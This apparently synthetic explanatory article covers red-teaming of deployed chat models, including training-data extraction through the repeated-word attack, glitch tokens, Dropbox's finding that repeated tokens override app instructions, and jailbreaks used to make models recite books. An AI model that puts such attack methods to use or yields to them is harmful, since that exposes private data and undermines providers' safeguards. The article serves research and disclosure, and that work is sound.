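# Testing deployed chat models for unusual failures, and how AI companies respond when attacks are disclosed

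## Deployed chat models and the failures that ordinary use does not show

A chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Once a company offers one to the public or to customers, it is called a deployed model (or production model), a term that also covers the filters and limits around the model. Any regular user of deployed models will see them get facts wrong and refuse harmless requests, but other faults go unnoticed for months or years. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and after a while it began to output pieces of the text that its developer, OpenAI, had trained it on.

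Searching for hidden faults is part of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Judging this work requires some knowledge of the layers between a user's message and the model, because any of them can cause or hide a failure.

### From base model to product

A deployed chat model is built around a language model, which takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes a scheme for picking the token in which the software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities, discards all but the most likely tokens and draws at random from those that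 remain. If it keeps only one token, the choice is not random. Otherwise the same prompt can produce different replies, which makes faults harder to reproduce.

The provider first trains a base model on a very large body of writing, from which it learns only to continue text. The base model will complete half a sentence, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), and describes the rest in general terms.

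Alignment training turns the model into an assistant. The provider trains it further on examples of good replies and on human judgements of its output, until it keeps to one chat persona and refuses certain requests.

In a chat product, software wraps each user message in a set format before adding it to the text that the model continues. OpenAI (2025) published the format for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Each message starts with a marker and the sender's role, followed by a second marker, the content, and a closing marker. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and when instructions conflict, the role earlier in that list takes precedence. After the user's message, the software adds the opening of an assistant message, and the model continues from there, writing first its reasoning, in a channel not meant for users, and then its answer.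 Customers who reach the model through an API, the interface for developers' own programs, never handle the wrapping. In OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, the application rather than the model sets every message's role.

This wrapper blocks the simplest test of a base model, which is to give it some text and see how it continues. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that a chat model always starts at the beginning of an assistant's turn, whatever the user has typed. Alignment training also makes the model evade requests to continue a text. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the start of a memorized passage about the BBC's staff numbers and asked it to continue, it replied that they had not supplied the complete information.

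Providers also add their own text to conversations. Anthropic, for example, starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, so a change in the app's behaviour may not appear there. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search off.

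Providers also add filters to deployed models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, distinguish model-level safeguards, such as learned refusals, from system-level ones, such as filters on inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a recent example that combines both kinds: trained refusals, classifiers (programs that sort activity into permitted and forbidden), detection of abuse after it happens, and stricter limits on risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different treatment. If the monitor for unauthorized actions pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, while over the API the task stops. The provider also sets terms of use and rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send.

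### What an outsider can see

In the consumer app, a tester sees their own messages and the model's replies, but not the system prompt that comes before them. Through the API, a tester can write the system prompt, run thousands of queries automatically, and, on some models, adjust the temperature or see the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

What customers can see and control depends on the model. In Liu and colleagues' April 2026 comparison, OpenAI's older GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens and let customers control how tokens were picked. Claude allowed this control but returned no probabilities, and GPT-5 offered neither. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* includes a notice that available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer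 quoted an error message ruling out token probabilities for reasoning models, but reported getting some from GPT-5.1.

When token probabilities are no longer available, testers can see which token the model produced but not how close the others were to being chosen. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that probabilities make test results less noisy, but that outsiders can also use them to work out a model's size and architecture, which a provider may prefer to keep secret.

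Only the provider holds the weights (the numbers set during training), the full training data and the records of its own filters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. The provider typically has white-box access and can trace a behaviour back to training data or compare the weights of two versions. A company that builds a service on someone else's model has grey-box access, meaning its own logs, prompts and document stores. An outsider with black-box access can observe only inputs, outputs and timing.

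The term "grey-box" is used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or the activity of its inner layers. A business with excellent logs but no such view has black-box access under this definition, but grey-box access under one that counts logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

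Providers can also update a system without telling anyone, which makes testing harder for outsiders. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to keep transcripts with times and API versions, but they list proving which model version produced a reply as an unsolved problem. If a test that worked in March fails in April, investigators can't tell from the transcripts alone whether the provider repaired the model, added a filter, or the result differed by chance. Repeating the test many times would at least help rule out chance, but rate limits can make this difficult.

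### Four failures that are easy to confuse

"Outside normal usage" here means input that a person with an everyday purpose would be unlikely to send because it is strange in form, highly repetitive, or sent thousands of times with small changes. Such input can cause at least four kinds of failure, which reports often conflate.

A model *diverges* when it does a repetitive task correctly for a while, then stops and writes unrelated text, as ChatGPT did when repeating a word. The unrelated text need not come from the training data. Most of what ChatGPT wrote after diverging was nonsense, and Nasr and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B, a smaller model from Meta, also diverged but emitted no training text.

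*Extraction* means getting a model to output memorized training text word for word or nearly so. It can happen while the model is doing what it was asked to do, as in 2025 experiments where Ahmed and colleagues recovered 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A *jailbreak* gets an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. For example, someone who is refused help with a fraud might reword the request until the model complies. A jailbreak need not involve extraction, since the answer may be entirely new text, but the two can occur together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused to recite books, and Ahmed and colleagues had to jailbreak both to extract any of the text.

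Finally, there may be an *ordinary software flaw* in the app around the model. Suppose a storage error shows one customer another customer's chat history. This could look like a leak from the training data, but the fault is not in the model and retraining would not fix it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example, an invented case, shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a failure. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorized transaction. Someone may have poisoned the training examples or planted instructions in text the assistant reads. A document store may be corrupt, an update may have changed the model, or the payment tool may have a weak permission check. The firm, the model's provider and a regulator would each hold different evidence and could reasonably reach different conclusions.

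### Two meanings of "memorized"

A model has memorized particular training text when it has stored the text and can reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues use two definitions. Here, X is the training set and Gen is the routine that turns a prompt into output.

- A text x from X is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- A text x is *discoverably memorized* if X contains p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x.

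The second definition lets the tester use the real preceding text as the prompt, so it suits testers who have the training data. Usually, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. When the training set is secret, outsiders have to guess what is in it.

The two definitions cover overlapping sets of text, and neither set contains the other. Nasr and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with a public training set, and found 5,010 discoverable passages in their sample. The model produced only 1,799 of those in response to prompts made without the training set, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. The same prompts also produced 618 passages that were not discoverable.

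With ChatGPT the gap was far wider. The team gave it the openings of the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it, and it completed 3.5 percent of them word for word. A related model without the conversational format, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75 percent. The standard test therefore missed most of the text that ChatGPT was already known to have memorized. The researchers concluded that outsiders would struggle to check such a model's privacy without access to its base model.

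Extracting a passage is therefore strong evidence that it was in the training data, but failing to extract it is only weak evidence that it was not. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a failed extraction as no evidence of absence, because models do not memorize all their training data and a given procedure does not extract everything they memorize.

Whether a test reveals a given passage also depends on chance. If the passage has probability q of appearing in response to one query, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in a thousand, a single query will almost certainly miss the passage, but a thousand queries will find it about 63 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore measure risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. Their standard, (l, b)-inextractability, requires that any attacker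 with only black-box access need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected run of l tokens. With b = 10, that is 1,024 queries, which offers little protection against an attacker who automates them.

### Vulnerability and exploit

Security engineers distinguish a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in a system, from an *exploit*, which is a way of using that flaw. The 2023 ChatGPT work illustrated the distinction with a website that asks for a user name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. The vulnerability is the pasting, since the database cannot distinguish a name from an instruction. One exploit is to enter a "name" that is really an order to delete the table of users. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was the repeated word. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorized training text and that it could diverge. A filter against repeated words would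 leave both in place.

### Who does the testing

The provider's own staff are best placed to examine a deployed model because they can switch off layers of protection. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra on the bare model, without the classifiers that surround it in production. Half the prompts in its fixed test sets came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, to check that the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Such results describe only one layer of the system that customers use.

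Providers also invite outside testers. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside access is often only black-box, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* it remains at the developer's discretion.

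Academics, loosely defined to include some industry researchers, mostly work through the commercial API. Researchers from five universities and Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI, wrote the 2023 ChatGPT paper.

Business customers test less systematically, but they have logs and monitor their own services. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think these customers are the first to detect incidents more often than anyone else.

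Ordinary users find failures because so many people use the models. OpenAI builds one of its accuracy tests from conversations that ChatGPT users flagged as containing factual errors. But users can flag only the errors they recognise. In August 2023 several people independently came across ChatGPT's strange behaviour with repeated words, and according to Nasr and colleagues, none of them realised that they were looking at training data.

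## How unusual failures have been found

People have found unusual failures in chat models by accident, by reviewing their own products, by working through a model's vocabulary, and by deliberately collecting mistakes. These approaches reveal different failures, and several people can see the same failure before anyone understands it.

### An accident during other research

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when ChatGPT responded very strangely to a prompt containing a repeated word. He and his colleagues did not understand the output. When they first analysed it on 31 July, they found long stretches of it in The Pile, a public collection of training text they had used in earlier research.

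Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that for those twenty days they knew no more than the people who posted about the same oddity in August. But the team had studied memorization for years and had a large training set they could search. The parts of the output that were not nonsense looked like ordinary web writing, which a language model can also make up, so only a search could show that some of it already existed.

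Chance discoveries of this kind are more likely when the fault looks odd on the screen. If ChatGPT had included a memorized paragraph in a fluent, sensible answer, Nasr would have had little reason to examine it more closely.

### A customer's security review

Dropbox, the file-storage company, ran into the same behaviour three months before Nasr did. In April 2023, its security staff were reviewing features it had built on OpenAI's models when they found a case of prompt injection, in which text from a user makes the model depart from the application's instructions. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that repeated sequences of characters in the user's part of the prompt were enough to make the models disregard Dropbox's instructions and write things unrelated to the question. In one later test, the engineers asked GPT-3.5 what context they had provided, and it wrote about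 the health of dogs in explicit anatomical terms.

The engineers thought such answers were hallucinations, content that the model had made up. They published the injection problem that summer, and in October they narrowed the cause from repeated characters to repeated tokens. They connected the problem with training data only after Nasr and colleagues published their paper in November.

Dropbox had asked whether a user could override the company's instructions, and found that users could. That was enough for a company protecting its own product to act on. Tracing the strange text to its source would have required a different investigation, comparing it with a large body of web text. A review like this also concentrates on the prompts of one company's products, so it can easily miss faults that only other customers' prompts would trigger.

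### A search through the vocabulary

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have 50,257 each. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that are common in a sample of text. A string that appears often enough can become a single token. Training then gives each token an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

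Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across a fault in this machinery while at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. They were trying to compute which prompt makes a given output most likely, and as part of this they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they report that the same handful of unfamiliar strings kept coming up. They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings. Their second guess, that the tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings, was right for many of them. Web searches for the strings turned up nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT about one, and it repeated the string back as "distribute".

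The pair then searched for such tokens deliberately. They asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, at temperature zero, which was meant to keep the replies from varying. A program discarded the tokens that came back more or less intact, which left a few thousand. Asking ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50 cut the number to 374. About 241 of these merely confused ChatGPT. Many were fragments of familiar words, such as "physics", which it completed instead of repeating. The other 133 or so were, in the pair's words, "truly weird". ChatGPT stalled or substituted an unrelated word, while the GPT-3 model produced evasions, religious pronouncements and insults. Some replies changed from one attempt to the next even at temperature zero.

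They offered what they called a partial explanation. They suggested that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web data, including text from the backends of shopping sites, game logs and Reddit threads, and then trained the models on a cleaner selection. A string could be common enough in the raw data to get its own token but almost absent from the training data, so the model never learned how to handle it.

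Some evidence supports this explanation. Several of the strings turned out to be the usernames of members of a Reddit group that counts towards infinity. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a follow-up, linked others to Minecraft logs, and a Bitcoin developer whose username was among the tokens introduced himself in the comments as "apparently one of the GPT3 basilisks". Watkins said in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) that the models repeated near-identical strings without trouble, which suggests that the problem lay in the tokens themselves and not in their subject matter. But Rumbelow told the same reporter that a lack of training did not fully explain how weird the replies were, and the pair could not check without seeing the model's training data.

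OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment. By 14 February, nine days after the post went up, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the older models still malfunctioned. Watkins had already warned that a patch would not fix the underlying problem.

Newer models have new vocabularies, which contain new *glitch tokens*, as researchers now call such entries. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, an index of posts on the subject, lists finds in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *GlitchPatch* that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but some of the support they cite is thin. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which need not involve a glitch token, and for Opus 5 they cite a forum post. The GPT-5 case is more interesting for its method, because its finder started from the public weights of gpt-oss and found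 evidence that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites.

Tang and colleagues' own measurements are firmer. They asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that definition, 11.9 to 19.5 percent of a model's vocabulary consists of glitch tokens, compared with the 0.3 percent that Rumbelow and Watkins found truly weird. Part of the gap comes from the stricter test. For 15 to 29 percent of the flagged tokens, the model failed only the counting task, and miscounting letters is not bizarre behavior. Still, flagged tokens often cause practical problems. In a sample of 2,000 per model on five models, 70.7 percent of the flagged tokens led to at least one failure when the model had to answer a question about the string, copy it, or complete it in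 code.

Glitch tokens are hard to remove. When the researchers deleted the merge rules that produce them, they repaired 37 to 41 percent of the faulty tokens in two models but broke so many normal ones that the total number of faulty tokens rose. Removing one fragment, for example, stopped the tokenizer from assembling the word "Infrastructure". Their own method keeps the vocabulary unchanged and replaces each known glitch token in the input with other tokens that spell the same string. This repaired 85 percent of them without harming normal tokens.

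A search like this tests every token in the vocabulary, but only with the prompts the searcher chooses. ChatGPT leaked training text when it repeated ordinary words at length, but asking it to repeat one of them once would not have revealed this. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), glitch tokens come from too few training examples, whereas the ethically troubling clusters of vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, seem to come from too many. A search for undertrained tokens does not catch such clusters.

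### Collecting mistakes on purpose

Users often post screenshots of chatbots failing at tasks a child could do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built a test from such failures. They gathered widely shared examples from X and Reddit, expanded them into a pilot set of 500 questions, and identified the individual skills the questions required. They then wrote new questions for each skill.

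A new question qualified only if at least one of five current models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple, relatable and shocking, meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every question family. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all four variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The drop still matters to people looking for faults, because an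 error that appears in one try out of thirty is easy to dismiss as a fluke. Misreadings of images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text.

The selection rules also limit what the exam can find. It grades answers to single questions that an ordinary person might ask. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to repeat a word forever, so that request would probably have failed on relatability. A grader who checks only for the right answer also has no reason to ask where a wrong one came from. The team filtered the questions in May and June 2026 using five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI), so the questions lean towards those models' weaknesses, and small differences between companies' scores mean little.

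Google keeps 432 of the questions private to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. It has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, in a contest open until 15 December 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The prize is $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions.

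Such collections constantly need new questions as models improve. SimpleBench, a public test with over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning, was meant to document where people without special training beat the best models. The human score of 83.7 percent comes from only nine people, so the difference between it and Claude Fable's 81.9 percent means very little. The organisers have since struck out their claim that people outperform every model.

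### Does heavy use show that a fault is absent?

When Nasr and colleagues published the ChatGPT leak, OpenAI had said that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, and the team guessed that people had spent more than a billion hours with it. As far as they could tell, nobody else had noticed how often it could be made to emit training text. They compare such flaws to security holes that go undiscovered in ordinary software, sometimes for decades. If the comparison holds, a long record of trouble-free use is weak evidence that a model has no such flaw.

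The claim is easier to test if one separates the things that must happen before a fault becomes known. The expected number of reports is roughly

E = n × t × f × r

where n is the number of prompts that people send, t is the share of prompts with the form that triggers the fault, f is the chance that such a prompt sets it off, and r is the chance that whoever sees the result recognises it and reports it. If the prompts are independent, the probability of no reports at all is about e^(−E).

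As an invented example, suppose that people send ten billion prompts, one in a billion has the right form to trigger a fault, the fault appears in one in ten of those, and one in a hundred people who see it recognise it. The expected number of times someone recognises the fault, E, is then 0.01, so there is a 99 percent chance that nobody recognises it even though it exists. If nobody does, someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the fault existed should lower their estimate only to 49.7 percent. An attacker who knows the right form of prompt would still succeed one time in ten.

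If any prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the fault and the other assumptions stay the same, E rises to 100, and it becomes practically impossible that nobody reports the fault. Heavy use without any reports is therefore very good evidence against faults that ordinary prompts trigger and ordinary people recognise.

In February 2024, ChatGPT began to write sentences that made no sense, and users immediately posted examples. One user, quoted in PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), wrote, "I wasn't doing anything different than how I normally use it". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. OpenAI was investigating the problem on Tuesday, and its status page showed all systems working by late Wednesday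 morning.

Glitch tokens cause failures that are easy to notice but rarely triggered. A model asked to repeat one could reply with an insult. The GPT-2 vocabulary dates from 2019, but the failure stayed undocumented until 2023 because hardly anyone asked a model to repeat those particular strings.

The repeated-word leak fits the finders' account less well. Dropbox saw the strange behaviour only about five months after ChatGPT's launch, and the August posters saw it too. Use and routine testing revealed the symptom more than once. The obstacle was r, because the witnesses saw gibberish or apparent hallucinations and could not tell that some of it was training text. People therefore ran into the fault during the billion hours without recognising it, and another billion hours from the same kind of user might not have helped much.

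A lack of reported failures also deserves less weight because someone who finds a way to extract private data may prefer to keep the method secret. And whenever the provider changes the system, the prompts people have already tried become weaker evidence of how it behaves. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins complained that the system was "changing daily, and in a rather opaque way".

Targeted tests avoid the problem of rare triggers because the tester sends only the suspicious kind of prompt. Garak, an automated scanner for language models, now tests for the repeated-word failure. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a run on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in which the model passed 254 of 256 attempts. Those attempts give a usable estimate of how often this test triggers the failure, which ten billion ordinary conversations might never provide. But a scanner can run such a test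 only after someone has found the trigger.

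## Checking that a model's output is really training data

Language models can invent convincing text, so anyone who claims to have extracted training text has to show that the model didn't make it up, usually without access to the training set.

A tester checking whether a model's output is memorized training data can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a passage that the tester counts as memorized although the model could have produced it without storing it. A *false negative* is a memorized passage that the tester misses. Stricter matching rules produce fewer false positives but more false negatives.

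### A corpus to search

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2 and checked it by typing it into Google. They confirmed about 600 passages, or roughly 0.00001 percent of the training data. Nobody could tell whether GPT-2 leaked only this much or checking by hand was too slow to find more.

Nasr and colleagues automated the check. Since OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training set secret, the researchers built a substitute of about nine terabytes from four public collections of training text: The Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). All four include pages from Common Crawl, so they probably overlap with ChatGPT's training set.

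Reading nine terabytes for every phrase would take far too long, so the team built a *suffix array*, a sorted index of every ending of the text. The word "banana" has six endings, which in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Any string that occurs in a text begins one of its endings. To look for "nan", a program goes to the middle of the sorted list, works out which half "nan" would fall in, discards the other half and repeats. In a list of nine trillion endings, this takes about 43 steps.

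The index stores only the position where each ending starts, but it still came to 45 terabytes. The team split it into 32 parts and loaded them into memory one at a time. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

### Why 50 tokens

Short matches are weak evidence that a model is reproducing training data. In one transcript, ChatGPT wrote "I mean, it was dark, but", ten tokens that also occur in the corpus but that anyone might write. The same transcript contains a long list of a fantasy author's series and co-authors, which is much harder to produce by chance.

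The team therefore counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 words, agreed exactly. To choose this number, they compared their largest training set with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also required the text to be reasonably varied, to exclude matches such as repeated blanks and lists of numbers.

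The researchers call the 50-token threshold "somewhat arbitrary". A different threshold would have changed the number of passages counted as memorized, but when they tried others, the models that memorized more at 50 tokens generally still did. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single count.

A longer match is usually less likely to be a coincidence. If a model gives each correct next token a 90 percent chance, it will reproduce 10 tokens 35 percent of the time but 50 tokens only 0.5 percent of the time. Most prose is much less predictable than that, but some long texts are very predictable. For example, the passages recovered from ChatGPT include alphabetical lists of countries, which a model could write without having stored any particular copy. A bitcoin address is shorter than 50 tokens, but it is random, so an exact match is very convincing evidence that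 the output is training data.

The news comparison is also limited because it only shows how often people happen to write the same words as each other. A language model is built to predict what people write, so it may match more than 25 tokens of a text it has not memorized. The 2023 paper did not measure how often ChatGPT would match text that it could not have memorized.

### What the corpus missed

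To find out how many memorized passages the corpus missed, Nasr and colleagues took 494 outputs from ChatGPT, split them into 50-token pieces and searched for each piece on Google by hand. The automatic method had flagged 70 of the outputs, or 14 percent. The manual search found 150, or 30 percent. (The paper's list of contributions calls these "potentially memorized strings", so neither figure is the share of memorized text in ChatGPT's output generally.)

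The automatic count is a lower bound because a passage can be in OpenAI's training set but missing from the nine terabytes. The manual searchers also used a looser rule, accepting nearly identical text, while the automatic method required an exact 50-token match. The paper does not report how many of the 80 additional outputs came from the wider search and how many from the looser rule.

The manual search more than doubled the count of memorized outputs. The team had estimated that doubling the corpus would reveal only about 20 percent more memorized text, and had thought the corpus large enough for nearly tight estimates. The estimate assumed that any new data would resemble the old, which the team already had reason to doubt because the 400 gigabytes of The Pile had produced more matches than the full terabyte of RefinedWeb.

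Manual searching can also produce false positives. A page that Google finds may be newer than the model's training data, or its author may have pasted in text from ChatGPT. The automatic count is a safe lower bound only if such errors, and predictable passages like the country lists, are rarer than the matches it misses.

Checking only for exact copies can miss much of the training data a model reproduces. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia. They could extract 1.42 percent of the passages when they counted only exact copies, and 2.57 percent when they allowed small differences. In a test of an older Llama model on *The Great Gatsby*, one passage had a 14 percent chance of appearing word for word. Counting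 two near-copies as well raised the chance to 36 percent.

### Calibrating against text the model has not seen

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026) argues that even a word-for-word match proves nothing until the tester knows how readily the model produces comparable text from outside its training data. The simplest example is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B correctly repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 newer ones. A tester who tried only the training passages could report a 70 percent extraction rate, even though the model was copying from the prompt.

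More serious methods can fail in the same way. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. One of their examples was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. Using a slightly relaxed version of the test, the 2026 team found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce this 17-token line. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Passing this test therefore does not show that Llama memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

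The paper's remedy is to set the threshold by using passages that the model cannot have memorized:

1. The tester collects *controls*, which are passages of the same kind and length as those under test, but from outside the training data. Usually this means that someone wrote them after the training ended.
2. For each control, the tester gives the model the preceding text and computes the probability that it continues with the control word for word. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens.
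3. The tester picks an acceptable rate of false positives and sets the threshold to match. With 5,000 controls and a rate of one in a thousand, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.
4. The tester scores the suspected training passages in exactly the same way and counts as memorized only those above the threshold.

In general, with N controls and an acceptable false-positive rate α, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. If a passage was not in the training data and is comparable to the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top K, and so becomes a false positive, is at most K/(N + 1). Here that is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1 percent.

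The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They first had the model always choose the most likely token. When it had to produce the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the unseen passages exactly right. About a quarter of the apparent extraction can therefore be explained by prediction alone. When it had to produce 50 tokens, it succeeded with 0.74 percent of the training passages and just one of the 5,000 unseen passages, which turned out to contain older text.

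They then compared probabilities, allowing one false positive in a thousand. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 95 percent to count as memorized. For 50 tokens, about one in 112,000 was enough, because the model almost never assigns even that high a probability to unseen text of that length. After subtracting the expected false positives, 1.06 percent of passages were memorized in the 10-token test and 2.64 percent in the 50-token test. The longer test gave better evidence of memorization, although it produced fewer exact copies.

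The method's accuracy depends on the choice of controls. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will count too many passages as memorized. If some controls contain old text that the model has memorized, the threshold will be too high. The team found 12 such passages among its 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing them raised the measured rate of memorization from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting.

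For books, the researchers compared each title in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book and used the highest score among its remaining passages as the threshold. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but effectively none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. The older and newer books may not be well matched, because a model trained on thousands of reviews of *The Da Vinci Code* may find its characters and plot easier to predict than those of a new novel, even if it has memorized none of the prose. But 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorized when the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold.

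Most of this memorized text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The paper therefore proposes calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the calibrated test and someone could obtain it with a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3 percent.

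### The problem of famous passages

The 50-token rule can miss memorized text. If a chatbot recites John 3:16 from the King James Bible without a mistake, nearly everyone would say it has memorized the verse, but the rule would not count it because the verse has only 25 words, perhaps 35 tokens. Psalm 23 is long enough, but a model can break up the exact match by switching between translations, such as by writing "I lack nothing" where the King James version has "I shall not want".

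The news comparison does not help with such passages, because it left out direct quotations. Two unrelated articles that both quote the psalm could easily share more than 25 tokens. Many sermons, novels and web pages quote these verses, so a perfect recitation is almost no evidence of whether any particular book was in the training data.

Calibration would probably classify the verse correctly, since a model will give it a far higher probability than other prose of the same length. But there are no new King James verses to use as controls. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* discusses the same problem with Sherlock Holmes stories and suggests comparing them with other mysteries or English prose in general, and stating that the comparison is looser. Such controls would be too lenient for the Bible, because a model that has learned the style from other sources will give any biblical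 sentence a higher probability than a sentence from a newspaper report.

Famous passages can also spoil the controls for other texts. Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". If the researchers had left those lines in, the threshold would have been too high for most of *The Hunger Games* to pass.

### Which claims hold up

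Calibration weakens claims most when they are based on short matches. Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) examines a prominent example, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) by Xinyue Liu, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained commercial models further on novels, then gave them detailed summaries of passages from other books and asked them to write out each passage 100 times. They counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book, and reported that some models could reproduce 85 to 90 percent of a book.

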